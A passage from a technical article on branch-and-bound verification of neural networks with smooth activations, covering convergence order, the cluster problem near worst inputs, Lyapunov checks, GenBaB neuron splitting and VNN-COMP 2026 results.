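| 10 | 550 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

With d inputs, a Taylor model of degree 2 has (d + 2)/2 times as many coefficients as a linear bound, or 3.5 times as many for five inputs and 6 times as many for ten. If we count only coefficients, third-order convergence reduces the total work except with one or two inputs at a loose tolerance.

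Two things weaken this conclusion. The polynomial's range is easy to find for G because its inputs do not interact, but finding it may take much more computation for other networks. Branch and bound also gains much less from a higher order than a grid does. In Sharifi and Fazlyab's runs, going from order one to order two reduced the number of branches only three- to fivefold. If order three brought a similar gain, it would save time only if each box took no more than a few times as long as at order two.

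In the worst case, where the absolute weights into each neuron add up to S, an extra layer multiplies the second-order prefactor by S² and the third-order prefactor by S³. The number of boxes along each side scales with the square root of the second-order prefactor or the cube root of the third-order one, so it grows by a factor of S either way. A higher order therefore improves the dependence on the tolerance but not the growth with depth. For deep networks, tighter pre-activation intervals or Hessian bounds that keep the signs are likely to save more boxes than raising the polynomial's degree.

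## How many boxes gather around the worst input

Branch and bound needs small boxes only near the worst input, where the property comes closest to failing. With McCormick's relaxation and a tolerance of 0.001, a uniform grid for the five-input network G has 2.1 × 10⁷ boxes. Branch and bound, which halves boxes until it can discard them, proves the same bound with 4,129 boxes.

### How wide a box can stay

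Suppose the property holds with slack ε at the worst input x*, so that h(x*) = ε. At any other input, h(x) = ε + m(x), where the margin m(x) measures how much farther x is from failing than x*. A lower bound of order β with prefactor K is at most K · w^β too low on a box of width w, so the loop can discard the box as soon as

K · w^β < m + ε,

where m is the smallest margin on the box. If the user accepts a tolerance instead, the tolerance takes the place of the slack and the condition is the same.

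Near x, a box can therefore be about ((m(x) + ε)/K)^(1/β) wide. Dividing the region's volume by the local box volume gives the number of boxes:

N ≈ ∫ (K / (m(x) + ε))^(d/β) dx.

Setting m to zero everywhere gives back the uniform count.

At a worst input x* in the interior of the region, the slope is zero and the margin usually grows like (λ/2) · r². Here r is the distance from x* and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian of h at x*. Within a distance of √(2ε/λ), the margin is smaller than ε and the boxes have nearly their minimum width.

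At order two, doubling the distance from the worst input x* doubles the box width, so a shell twice as far out has the same number of boxes. The number of shells grows like log(1/ε), and so does the total number of boxes. At order one, the width quadruples, so each shell has fewer boxes than the one inside it and most boxes are close to x*. At order three, the width grows by a factor of only 1.6, so most boxes are far from x*, where ε hardly matters.

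| Order | Uniform grid | Adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ε^(−d) | ε^(−d/2) |
| 2 | ε^(−d/2) | log(1/ε) |
| 3 | ε^(−d/3) | bounded |

For g, the curvature at the maximum is λ = 0.320. With interval arithmetic and ε = 0.001, the integral gives about 100 boxes, compared with 840 for the uniform grid. With McCormick's relaxation, five boxes are enough instead of 13. Their edges are at −1, −0.5, −0.079, 0.079, 0.5 and 1.

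### The cluster problem

Global optimisation has the same difficulty, because a solver has to rule out lower values near the best point it has found. Du and Kearfott named this the cluster problem in their 1994 paper, *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*.

They assume that the loop has cut everything near the minimiser into boxes of width w and that the minimiser is at a corner where boxes meet. They then group the boxes into square rings. Ring n starts at a distance of n · w, so the margin there is at least λ(nw)²/2. The loop discards the ring if this exceeds K · w^β, which happens when

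n > √(2K · w^(β−2) / λ).

If n is the last ring that survives, the cluster is a cube with 2(n + 1) boxes along each side. The printed theorem has 2n + 1, which cannot be right when the minimiser is at a corner, because 2^d boxes meet there. At order two, the condition does not depend on the width w, so the cluster has the same number of boxes at every width. At order one, the number of boxes in the cluster grows like w^(−d/2) as w shrinks.

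Du and Kearfott tested this on two functions with two inputs, a simple quadratic and the "six-hump camel" function, which has two global minima among its 15 critical points. The table gives the number of boxes left at the end. The first-order bound is plain interval arithmetic, and the second-order bound expands the function around the centre of the box.

| Final width at most | Quadratic, order 1 | Quadratic, order 2 | Camel, order 1 | Camel, order 2 |
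|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 119 | 13 | 105 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 236 | 12 | 149 | 23 |
| 0.025 | 467 | 14 | 291 | 29 |
| 0.0125 | 927 | 12 | 571 | 29 |
| 0.00625 | 1,057 | 11 | 1,140 | 27 |

With two inputs, the first-order count should double each time the width is halved. It does so in most rows, although the last step for the quadratic adds only 14%. The second-order count stays roughly constant, as predicted.

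An optimiser also has to find the minimum value, and until it does, it compares boxes with a value slightly too high. Du and Kearfott show that this enlarges the cluster by an amount that depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. A verifier avoids this because the property sets the threshold in advance.

Neumaier refined the count in a 2004 survey of global optimisation. The inputs with a margin of at most ε form an ellipsoid, and dividing its volume by the volume of a box of width (ε/K)^(1/β) gives

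N ≈ γ · K^(d/β) · √(2^d/Δ) · ε^(d/2 − d/β),

where γ is the volume of the unit ball and Δ is the determinant of the Hessian at the minimiser. The determinant takes all the eigenvalues into account, so a function that is flat in only one direction no longer counts as flat in every direction.

For G with interval arithmetic, K is 2.1 and the formula gives about 7 × 10¹¹ boxes at ε = 0.001. The integral gives 1.2 × 10¹¹ because it allows for boxes up to twice as wide near the surface of the ellipsoid. Both counts are less than a millionth of the uniform grid's 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but still far too large.

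With McCormick's relaxation, K is 0.2 and the volume formula gives nine boxes, but at least 11 are needed. The ellipsoid is a ball of radius 0.079, and a box centred on it extends only 0.035 in each direction, so the ball sticks out through all ten faces of the box. Wechsung and colleagues make the general objection that the volume comparison works only when the boxes are small enough to fill the ellipsoid closely. For fixed K and Δ, the comparison even implies that the cluster problem disappears in high dimensions, because the volume of the unit ball goes to zero.

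Schöbel and Scholz's count does not have this flaw, but it does not separate the cluster from the rest of the region.

### A threshold for the prefactor

Wechsung and colleagues count the boxes needed to cover the ellipsoid instead of comparing volumes. They replace the ellipsoid with the smallest ball containing it, which has radius √(2ε/λ), and place one box of width √(ε/K) at its centre. At convergence order two, the ratio of the ball's radius to half the box's width is √(8K/λ), which does not depend on ε.

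If a neighbouring box is shifted by one full width in i of the d coordinates, its nearest point is √i half-widths from the centre. The ball reaches it only if i is less than 8K/λ. There are 2^i · (d choose i) such neighbours for each i, and adding these counts over all i below 8K/λ gives the bounds below.

| Prefactor K | Boxes that cover the ball | With five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 |
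| λ/8 to λ/4 | 1 + 2d | 11 |
| λ/4 to 3λ/8 | 1 + 2d² | 51 |
| 3λ/8 to λ/2 | 1 + (8/3)d − 2d² + (4/3)d³ | 131 |
| λ/2 to 5λ/8 | all shifts in up to 4 coordinates | 211 |

The published table has −3d² in the fourth row, but the theorem's own sum gives −2d². Above 9λ/4, the bound is

⌈2√(K/λ)⌉^(d−1) · (⌈2√(K/λ)⌉ + 2d · ⌈0.414 · √(K/λ)⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This bound is exponential in d, while for a fixed smaller K the bound is polynomial. If K is at most λ/8, there is no cluster, because a single box covers every input whose margin is at most ε. The earlier analyses had shown that order two removes the dependence on ε but had not identified these thresholds. Rescaling the inputs or the output changes K and λ by the same factor, so only their ratio matters.

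The ratio for g is exactly at the first threshold. McCormick's upper bound replaces the second neuron by its secant. The error at x = 0 is then w²/8 times that neuron's curvature, 0.320. The first neuron's curvature is 0.640 with the opposite sign, so the network's curvature is 0.640 − 0.320 = 0.320. Both K and λ/8 are therefore 0.040. At ε = 0.001, the box [−0.079, 0.079] contains every input where g is within 0.001 of its maximum, and McCormick's bound on this box is just accurate enough to discard it.

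For G, the smallest eigenvalue λ stays at 0.320 but K grows in proportion to d, so 8K/λ = d. The ball then reaches every neighbour except the 2^d that are shifted in all d coordinates, so the count is 3^d − 2^d.

| Inputs d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in the cluster | 1 | 5 | 19 | 65 | 211 |

These numbers do not depend on ε. They grow exponentially with d, even though the bound is polynomial in d for any fixed K, because each additional input moves K past another threshold. A bounding method whose prefactor did not grow with d would avoid this exponential growth.

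Looser lines give a larger bound on the cluster under these thresholds. On g, tangents at the right end of the pre-activation interval have a constant of 0.280 near x = 0, seven times McCormick's. With five inputs, K/λ is then 4.4, and the bound rises from 211 to 9,375 boxes. With interval arithmetic, the same covering argument gives at most 2.2 × 10¹² boxes at ε = 0.001, about three times the volume estimate.

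For αBB with a fixed α, the prefactor is αd/4, and Wechsung and colleagues write the last threshold as α ≤ 9λ/d. With α = 0.192, G meets this condition for up to 15 inputs.

### When the worst input is at a corner of the boxes

The theorem assumes that the minimiser is at the centre of a box. If it is inside a box but off centre, Wechsung and colleagues replace the box's width with twice the distance from the minimiser to the nearest side. When that distance is half what it would be at the centre, K has to be four times smaller for one box to suffice. At a corner the distance is zero, so the theorem gives no bound. A minimiser at a corner belongs to 2^d boxes, and the loop has to refine all of them.

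This happens in the running example if the loop always cuts in the middle. The first cut of [−1, 1] is at x = 0, which is the worst input, and it stays a corner from then on. The total for G can be worked out by hand if each split halves all five sides and so produces 32 boxes:

1. The first split gives 32 boxes of width 1 that meet at the origin. The bound on each of them is too loose, so the loop splits all 32, which gives 1,024 boxes of width ½.
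2. On a box of width w that touches the origin, McCormick's excess is about 0.02w² per input, or 0.1w² in total. This is half the excess of a centred box, and it first drops below 0.001 at w = 1/16.
3. The loop discards every other box at once. At least one input in such a box is at least w away from 0, which adds a margin of about 0.16w², while the excess from the other four inputs is at most 0.08w².
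4. Only the 32 boxes at the origin remain after each round, so each further round processes another 1,024 boxes. The rounds at widths ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 bring the total to 1 + 32 + 4 · 1,024 = 4,129.

At ε = 10⁻⁶ the loop needs five more rounds and processes 9,249 boxes. This growth is logarithmic, as expected from the integral for order two. A uniform grid at that tolerance would need about 5.7 × 10¹⁴ boxes.

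The integral itself gives only about 100 boxes at ε = 0.001 because it ignores how boxes fit together. It predicts well how the number of boxes changes with ε, but it can be too low by a large factor when boxes are about as wide as their distance from the worst input.

Each round processes 4^d boxes, which is about a million with ten inputs. Wechsung and colleagues mention back-boxing and epsilon-inflation as ways to avoid this. Both put a box around a minimiser found by a local search, so that no later cut passes through the minimiser. With ten inputs, this avoids refining 1,024 boxes that meet at the same point, but it does not reduce the number of neighbouring boxes that the ball reaches.

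### Worst inputs on the edge of the region

The slope is zero at a worst input only if that input is in the interior. Suppose instead that the worst input is a corner of the input region and that h rises with a slope of at least s in every coordinate as x moves inward. If xᵢ is the distance from the corner in coordinate i, the margin is at least about

s · (x₁ + … + x_d).

The inputs with a margin of at most ε then all lie within ε/s of the corner in each coordinate. A first-order method can discard boxes of width ε/K. If K ≤ s, one box covers all these inputs, and if K is larger, the number of boxes depends on K/s and d but not on ε. Doubling the distance from the corner doubles the margin, and so doubles the width of the boxes the method can discard. Each shell, twice as far out as the last, therefore needs the same number of boxes, and the total grows like log(1/ε), as it does for a second-order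 method when the worst input is in the interior.

Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, prove this for general constraints. They assume that the function rises from the minimiser at a rate of at least L > 0 in every direction that leads to an allowed point, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute coordinate differences. Convergence of order one then makes the number of boxes independent of ε, and a prefactor of at most L/4 removes the cluster. The factor of four is larger than in the corner argument because they cover a neighbourhood on all sides of the minimiser and allow for the function's curvature. Goldsztejn and colleagues had earlier observed the same scaling in an experiment and attributed it to the absence of a tangency between the allowed region and the function's level set.

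The minimum of g on [−1, 1] is at the endpoint x = −1, where the slope is 0.21. Suppose the property to verify is that g never falls more than ε below −0.9242. Interval arithmetic has a prefactor of 0.79 at x = −1.

| ε | Boxes near the corner minimum (g ≥ −0.9242 − ε) | Boxes near the interior maximum (g ≤ −0.7616 + ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | about 100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 50 | about 3,300 |

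Both columns are for interval arithmetic on the same network, and each count covers the whole region. With five inputs, the volume estimate gives about 18,000 boxes for the cluster at the corner, whatever the value of ε, and 7 × 10¹¹ for the cluster at the maximum when ε = 0.001. McCormick's relaxation needs only two boxes, [−1, −0.1] and [−0.1, 1], and proves the lower bound with no tolerance. On the first box, the relaxation has its minimum at x = −1, where it equals g.

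Often only some coordinates of the worst input are at the edge of their range. The inputs with a margin of at most ε extend over a length proportional to ε along each of those coordinates, and proportional to √ε along each of the others, where the slope is zero. With first-order boxes of width ε/K, only the coordinates that are not at the edge make the number of boxes in the cluster grow as ε shrinks. If there are k of them, the number grows as ε^(−k/2) instead of ε^(−d/2).

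On a small input region, a smooth network is close to linear and most of its slopes keep the same sign, so k can be much smaller than d. This may explain why ReachLipBnB's branch counts on the double integrator grew so slowly. With a first-order bound and two inputs, the count would grow tenfold for each tenfold reduction in the tolerance if the worst input were in the interior.

The same reasoning applies when the margin grows like r^p. The inputs with a margin of at most ε then extend over a distance of ε^(1/p), and the boxes are ε^(1/β) wide.

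| Margin grows like | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | log(1/ε) | bounded | bounded |
| r² | ε^(−d/2) | log(1/ε) | bounded |
| r⁴ | ε^(−3d/4) | ε^(−d/4) | ε^(−d/12) |

The first row also applies to a minimum at a kink, where the function rises linearly on every side. Kannan and Barton extend their result to this case. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its margin grows linearly away from an isolated worst input. A first-order bound is therefore enough to keep the number of boxes from growing as a power of 1/ε.

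The last row describes a worst input where the second derivative is also zero. Du and Kearfott note that their analysis fails there and that a bound of order three or more is needed. When the margin grows like r⁴, a bound of order three still lets the number of boxes grow faster than logarithmically, and order four is needed to make the growth logarithmic.

### Lyapunov functions, where the slack is zero

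Control engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system returns to rest. The system's state x changes at a rate F(x), and F(0) = 0, so the origin is an equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, and its value falls along every path the system can take. If V or the controller is a neural network, a verifier has to show that

V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · F(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in the region.

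Both expressions are exactly zero at the origin, so the worst input is known in advance and the slack there is zero. The plain loop therefore never ends.

A common remedy is to exclude a neighbourhood of radius r around the origin and verify only the rest. If the margin is quadratic, the integral then starts at r and does not depend on ε. As r shrinks, the integral grows like r^(−d) at order one and like log(1/r) at order two, and it stays bounded at order three.

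The running example gives a small Lyapunov candidate, V(x) = g(0) − g(x), which is zero at x = 0 and positive elsewhere on [−1, 1]. The table shows how many boxes are needed to prove that V is positive outside the excluded neighbourhood.

| Excluded radius r | Interval arithmetic, one input | Interval arithmetic, two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 520 | 8.7 × 10⁵ |
| 0.001 | 5,250 | 8.7 × 10⁷ |

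With McCormick's relaxation and one input, a box that starts at distance d from the origin can extend to almost 6d. Four or five boxes on each side of the origin are therefore enough at r = 0.001, and reducing r tenfold adds one or two more per side.

A first-order method does not always do this badly, because its prefactor can also go to zero at the equilibrium. Take the unstable system with rate x + u, where the controller is a single tanh neuron, u = −2 tanh(x), and let V = x²/2. The condition that V decreases is then

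2x · tanh(x) − x² > 0.

On a box [a, b] with a > 0, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound 2a · tanh(a) − b². For small a, this is positive as long as b is less than about 1.41a. Each box's width can therefore be a fixed fraction of its distance from the origin, and 21 boxes on each side cover everything from 0.001 to 1. Both terms here are products of factors that go to zero at the origin, so the interval error does too. In the candidate built from g, the neurons' outputs are far from zero at the origin and cancel only when combined, so the prefactor in the interval error stays fixed. The way a designer writes V can thus matter as much as the convergence order.

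A proof that excludes a neighbourhood of the equilibrium does not cover what happens inside it, so by itself it cannot show that the system settles at the equilibrium. Second derivatives can be used to cover the excluded region. For the candidate built from g, V and its slope are both zero at x = 0, and interval arithmetic proves that V″ is positive on [−0.4, 0.4], so V is positive on that interval except at 0. Outside it, the margin is at least about 0.02, and interval arithmetic needs only a few dozen boxes. For a sum of d copies, the Hessian is diagonal and the same argument works on the cube [−0.4, 0.4]^d.

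In global optimisation, Schichl, Markót and Neumaier use a related idea to counter the cluster effect. They use first, second and third derivatives in tests that prove a solution is unique within a region around it, called an exclusion region. The loop can then drop every box inside that region, even if the box's bound is loose.

In Lyapunov verification, the decrease condition often has to hold only where V(x) ≤ ρ for some level ρ. A verifier can then discard a box by proving either that the decrease condition holds on it or that V exceeds ρ on it. A box near the boundary of the set V(x) ≤ ρ may pass neither test until it is small.

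Kannan and Barton show that such nearly allowed points can form a cluster of their own. One of their examples is to minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0, where x = 0 is the only allowed point and the bound on the constraint is off by the width of the box. Points just below zero violate the constraint only slightly and have a lower objective value. Those that violate it by at most δ extend over a length of √δ, but the loop needs boxes about δ wide to rule out the ones farthest from zero. The number of boxes therefore grows at least as fast as 1/√δ as δ shrinks.

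The cause is that the violation x² grows only quadratically. If the violation or the objective grows linearly in every direction that leaves the allowed set, first-order bounds are enough here too. The violation grows linearly at the boundary of a Lyapunov level set if the gradient of V is nonzero there. But if ρ is the largest level at which the decrease condition holds, both tests have zero slack at the same point, and the loop may not end. A slightly smaller ρ gives the decrease test some slack there.

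Constraint propagation, which uses the constraints to shrink a box before bounding it, can also help solvers that split only some of the variables. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *Convergence-Order Analysis of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms for Constrained Problems*, find that it can raise the convergence order of these solvers and reduce clustering.

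## Splitting the neurons' input ranges instead of the network's inputs

A 28 × 28 image has 784 inputs, and halving each input range once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, about 10²³⁶. Verifiers for image networks therefore split pre-activation intervals instead of the input box. Splitting a neuron's interval [l, u] at a point p creates two subproblems, one for the inputs that give a pre-activation value of at most p and one for the rest. In each, the neuron's bounding lines have to hold only on a shorter interval, so they can lie closer to the curve.

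A ReLU neuron needs only one cut, at 0, because it is linear on each side. For tanh, it is not obvious where to cut or how many times. Shi and colleagues built GenBaB (general branch and bound) for this case. It is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on linear bound propagation.

### The GenBaB loop

1. Run linear bound propagation on the whole input box. Store each neuron's pre-activation interval and the linear bounds on its input in terms of x. Stop if the output bound already proves the property.
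2. Otherwise put the full set of intervals into a pool as the only subproblem.
3. Take a subproblem from the pool. For each neuron, look up a cut point and estimate how much a cut there would improve the output bound. Choose the neuron with the best estimate.
4. Create two children that differ from the parent in that one interval, and compute an output bound for each, with multipliers that enforce the cut.
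5. Discard the children that the bound proves safe and return the others to the pool. Continue until the pool is empty or time runs out.

A GPU handles many subproblems at once.

Computing a full bound for every candidate neuron in step 3 would take too long, so Shi and colleagues use an estimate called bound propagation with shortcuts. Splitting a neuron's interval changes only the bounding lines of the functions that take that neuron's value as input, so the verifier can reuse the stored backward pass down to those functions. One more step gives a bound of the form A · z + c, where z is the neuron's input. BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, stops early and drops the linear term A · z. GenBaB replaces z with the linear bounds stored in step 1 and takes the worst value over the input box.

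In the running example, the bound depends heavily on which neuron's input interval is split. With the best lines, the upper bound on g(x) = tanh(1 + x) − 2 tanh(1 + x/2) over [−1, 1] is −0.605, while the true maximum is −0.762. Halving the input interval of tanh(1 + x) doesn't change the bound, but halving that of tanh(1 + x/2) lowers it to −0.738. The secant under tanh(1 + x/2) causes all of the excess, because the best tangent to tanh(1 + x) already gives the same bound as the curve itself.

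GenBaB computes its cut points before verification starts. For every interval with endpoints between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, it tries the possible cut points and keeps the one that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces. GenBaB stores the results in a 4 MB table, where the verifier looks up the entry for the nearest interval. If the table has no valid entry, the verifier cuts the interval in the middle. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 for a tanh network, and one table works for every image. For products of two neurons' values, which occur in LSTMs and transformers, the step is 0.1 and the table grows to 800 MB.

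To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the intervals of the other neurons after a cut, so a neuron's gap shrinks only when the loop cuts that neuron. In input splitting, by contrast, one cut can shrink the intervals of every neuron that depends on that input.

### Why a cut needs a multiplier

A cut shortens the interval on which a neuron's lines must hold, but a plain backward pass still takes the worst value of the final linear function over the whole input box. *Closing the Loop* explains that, in ReLU networks, this happens because the pass bounds each neuron independently and so cannot use the constraint that a cut places on a neuron's input.

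Suppose a verifier has cut both neurons of g so finely that one subproblem covers only x between −0.81 and −0.79. Each neuron is then almost equal to its tangent, and the linear bound on g is almost exactly the tangent to g at −0.8,

−0.877 + 0.249 · (x + 0.8).

On the subproblem this line is at most −0.874. The plain pass instead maximises it over [−1, 1] and returns −0.428, its value at x = 1. If the property is g(x) ≤ −0.76, the verifier therefore cannot discard the subproblem, although g is about −0.87 there. Finer cuts around −0.8 do not help, because the line is already the tangent. The bound converges to the tangent's maximum over the whole region instead of its maximum over the subproblem.

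Constant bounds on each neuron would avoid this, since a constant has no slope to extend across the region, but they reduce the method to interval arithmetic, which has first-order error.

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues published for ReLU networks in 2021, solves the problem with Lagrange multipliers, and GenBaB adopts the method. In the branch where z ≤ p, the quantity p − z is never negative. For any β ≥ 0, the verifier can therefore add

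β · (p − z)

to an upper bound on the output, and the bound remains valid. In the example, the input of tanh(1 + x/2) is at most 0.605 on the subproblem. With β = 0.499 the added term has slope −0.249 in x, which cancels the slope of the tangent, and the bound drops from −0.428 to −0.874. For a lower bound the verifier subtracts the same term. In the branch z ≥ p the term is β · (z − p).

In a deep network, the verifier adds the term when the backward pass reaches the split neuron, then propagates it to the earlier layers with the rest of the bound. Since every multiplier β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, the verifier can search for good values with gradient steps, as it does for the slopes of the lines. With one hidden layer, the best multipliers give the same result as maximising the linear bound over only the inputs that satisfy all the cuts. If no input satisfies them, the upper bound falls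 without limit as the multipliers grow, and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

### What one cut gains

Away from 0, the largest gap between tanh and its best linear bound on a short interval of width w is about |tanh″| · w²/8, so halving the interval divides the gap by about four.

Intervals centred on 0 behave differently. On [−h, h] with small h, tanh(y) is close to y − y³/3 and the best line has a largest gap of h³/6. After a cut at 0, the secant on [0, h] lies below the curve by

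y · (h² − y²) / 3,

which is largest at y = h/√3, where it equals 2h³/(9√3) ≈ 0.128h³. The tangent parallel to the secant has the same largest gap on the other side. The cut therefore lowers the gap from 0.167h³ to 0.128h³, a factor of only 1.3. No other single cut does better by this measure, because one of the two pieces always contains [−h, 0] or [0, h].

Each half is narrower, but its maximum curvature is no smaller. Before the cut, the curvature's change of sign at 0 helped the line fit the function, and cutting there removes that benefit. Cutting each half in the middle reduces the largest gap to about 0.047h³. Four equal pieces therefore reduce the largest gap by a factor of 3.5 in total, compared with about 16 away from 0.

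| Interval and cut | Largest gap before | Largest gap after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] at 1 | 0.283 | 0.082 | 3.5 |
| [0.5, 1.5] at 1 | 0.078 | 0.023 | 3.4 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] at 0 | 0.0185 | 0.0141 | 1.3 |
| [−3, 3] at 0 | 0.645 | 0.436 | 1.5 |

If two neurons affect the output equally, a verifier should cut the one with interval [0.5, 1.5] long before the one with [−0.5, 0.5]. The intervals have the same width, but cutting the first removes about twelve times as much gap. A verifier that cut at 0, as is usual for ReLU, would make its first cut on each neuron at the point where cutting removes the least gap.

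GenBaB's criterion, the area between the lines, even makes 0 a poor cut point for a small centred interval. With the least-area lines, the area is h⁴/3 before the cut. A cut at p leaves (h⁴ − p⁴)/4 when |p| is at most h/2, so 0 is the worst choice in this range. The best cut points, at about ±0.63h, leave 0.226h⁴, compared with 0.250h⁴ at the centre. The difference is only about 10%, so a table of optimised cut points should help tanh networks little, and the experiments below support this.

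### Counting the subproblems that contain an input

Cutting the intervals of n neurons into k parts each gives kⁿ combinations, but most may be empty. With one hidden layer, each cut point p of neuron i corresponds to the hyperplane where the neuron's weighted sum equals p. The n neurons together give m = n(k − 1) hyperplanes, and m hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

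regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. Only combinations that correspond to a region contain any input. The table shows the difference for ten neurons and two inputs.

| Parts per neuron k | All combinations kⁿ | Non-empty, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 466 |
| 8 | 1.07 × 10⁹ | 2,486 |

For large k, the bound grows like (nk)^d / d!. The error of the output bound is at most the sum of the neurons' gaps, weighted by their output weights, and each gap shrinks like 1/k². To reach a tolerance of ε, k must grow like ε^(−1/2), so the number of non-empty combinations grows like ε^(−d/2). A second-order method on an input grid has the same exponent. Splitting the neurons' input ranges changes the constant but not the exponent, as long as the network has fewer inputs than neurons.

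If d is at least n, all kⁿ combinations can be non-empty, and the exponent is n/2. For a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the exponent is 50 instead of d/2 = 392, because the output depends on the image only through 100 weighted sums. An exponent of 50 is still far too large for a run that has to reach the asymptotic regime.

In deeper networks the boundaries are curved surfaces, so the hyperplane count does not apply, but a cruder argument gives the same exponent. Suppose the input region is divided into boxes so small that no neuron's input varies over a box by more than the width of one part of its interval. Each box then meets at most two parts per neuron, apart from shared endpoints, and so at most 2ᴺ combinations for N neurons. The side of these boxes shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so there are on the order of ε^(−d/2) of them. The constant 2ᴺ is enormous,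 and a verifier may also fail to recognise empty combinations, because it represents the cuts in later layers only through its relaxations.

For the network G, the sum of d copies of g, splitting a neuron's input range is the same as splitting the range of one of the network's inputs. With five copies and a tolerance of 0.001, the loop would have to split the input range of each tanh(1 + x/2) neuron into 29 parts. This gives 29⁵ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁷ combinations, the same as the number of boxes in the input grid for McCormick's relaxation.

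### GenBaB's experiments in 2024

Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tried to verify that no change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the classification. They removed images that plain CROWN could certify and images for which a gradient-based attack found a counterexample, and kept at most 100 per network. Each run was limited to 300 seconds on a single consumer GPU. The table gives the number of images certified. "4 × 100" means four layers of 100 neurons, and GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in language models.

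| Network | No splitting | BaBSR, cuts in the middle | New neuron choice | New choice and cut table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing the right neuron to split. The table of cut points added at most one verified image on any of the six sigmoid and tanh networks, as the small difference in area would suggest, but it added eight on the smaller GeLU network. On the larger GeLU network, the new method of choosing neurons did slightly worse on its own than the older heuristic.

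The gains shrink as networks grow. Splitting raised the count from 16 to 24 on a sigmoid network with four layers of 500 neurons, and from 6 to 10 on a tanh network with six layers of 100. With larger perturbations of 8/255, it raised the count from 11 to 19 for tanh but only from 34 to 35 for GeLU.

A second set of tests used eight older sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits. On six of them, GenBaB certified more images than the same verifier without splitting, for example 71 instead of 62 on a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons. On the other two, it certified no more images. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose on the remaining images, possibly because those networks had not been trained for robustness.

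The most striking improvements were on vision transformers, but splitting the smooth functions contributed little to them. On the smallest transformer, splitting raised the number of verified instances from 1 to 49, and splitting only the ReLU neurons already gave 47. On a benchmark from power-grid planning that combines ReLU, sigmoid, sine and products, verification without splitting proved 16 of the 22 properties without a known counterexample, splitting only the ReLU neurons proved up to 21, and GenBaB proved all 22.

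### The 2026 competition and newer methods

α,β-CROWN also won the most recent International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. It scored 2,344 points in the regular track. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant in two months, scored 2,279, and PyRAT came third with 1,814. The best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks receives 100 points, so the maximum was 2,400.

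These scores are weak evidence about smooth activations. None of the benchmarks that the report describes is a plain sigmoid or tanh network. Smooth functions appear alongside piecewise linear ones, as in the power-grid benchmark, the vision transformers and several networks that combine ReLU with sigmoids. The Lyapunov benchmark has no smooth functions, because its designers trained a ReLU network to approximate the dynamics of a quadrotor. A score of 100 also means only that no other tool did better, and α,β-CROWN received 100 points on one benchmark of hard image classifiers for solving 38 of 60 instances.

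Among the team descriptions of the three leading tools, only α,β-CROWN's mentions splitting general nonlinear functions. PyRAT bounds sigmoid and softmax, but it splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on large ones.

*BernBRS* (2026) handles networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials, which are smooth. At each step its algorithm scores the possible splits and cuts either one input or several neurons jointly. From sampled inputs it computes the mean and standard deviation of each chosen neuron's value, and uses them to set a narrow central interval for that neuron. Cutting all p neurons independently into below, inside and above their intervals would give 3^p children. The algorithm instead cuts the next neuron only within the central case of the previous one, which gives at most 2p + 1 children. For five neurons this is 11 instead of 243. The outer children are large,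 so the saving comes from postponing work in regions that may need little of it.

Other work uses the time to tighten bounds instead of splitting. Shmuel and Katz take heuristics designed to choose neurons for splitting and use them to choose neurons for joint bounds, reasoning that these heuristics already find the neurons with loose lines. Kern and colleagues search for slopes that improve the lines on the intervals the verifier already has. Both methods leave less time for splitting, but a verifier can use them alongside it.

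### Whether the order matters after a few thousand splits

Convergence order is arguably irrelevant to runs of this kind, because they make too few cuts to reduce the error much. A balanced tree with 4,096 subproblems has only 12 cuts on each path. Suppose 300 neurons contribute equally to the error of the output bound. A cut away from 0 removes about three quarters of one neuron's share, or 0.25% of the total, so 12 cuts remove 3%. Halving the total error would take 200 cuts on every path, and therefore 2²⁰⁰ subproblems. This estimate ignores the multipliers, which also restrict the inputs and can tighten the bound further, but their effect would have to be very large to change this conclusion.

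On this view, splitting succeeds when a few neurons cause most of the error and the initial bound is nearly good enough. This fits the experiments above, where the choice of neuron mattered far more than the cut points and splitting gained nothing on networks with loose initial bounds. The verifiers' success on ReLU networks also supports this view, since linear bounds on ReLU are only first-order accurate around its corner.

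The competition offers a rough check, though on ReLU networks. Kaulen designed the entry SuperSimple as a baseline that runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties proved, SuperSimple | Properties proved, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 54 | 139 |
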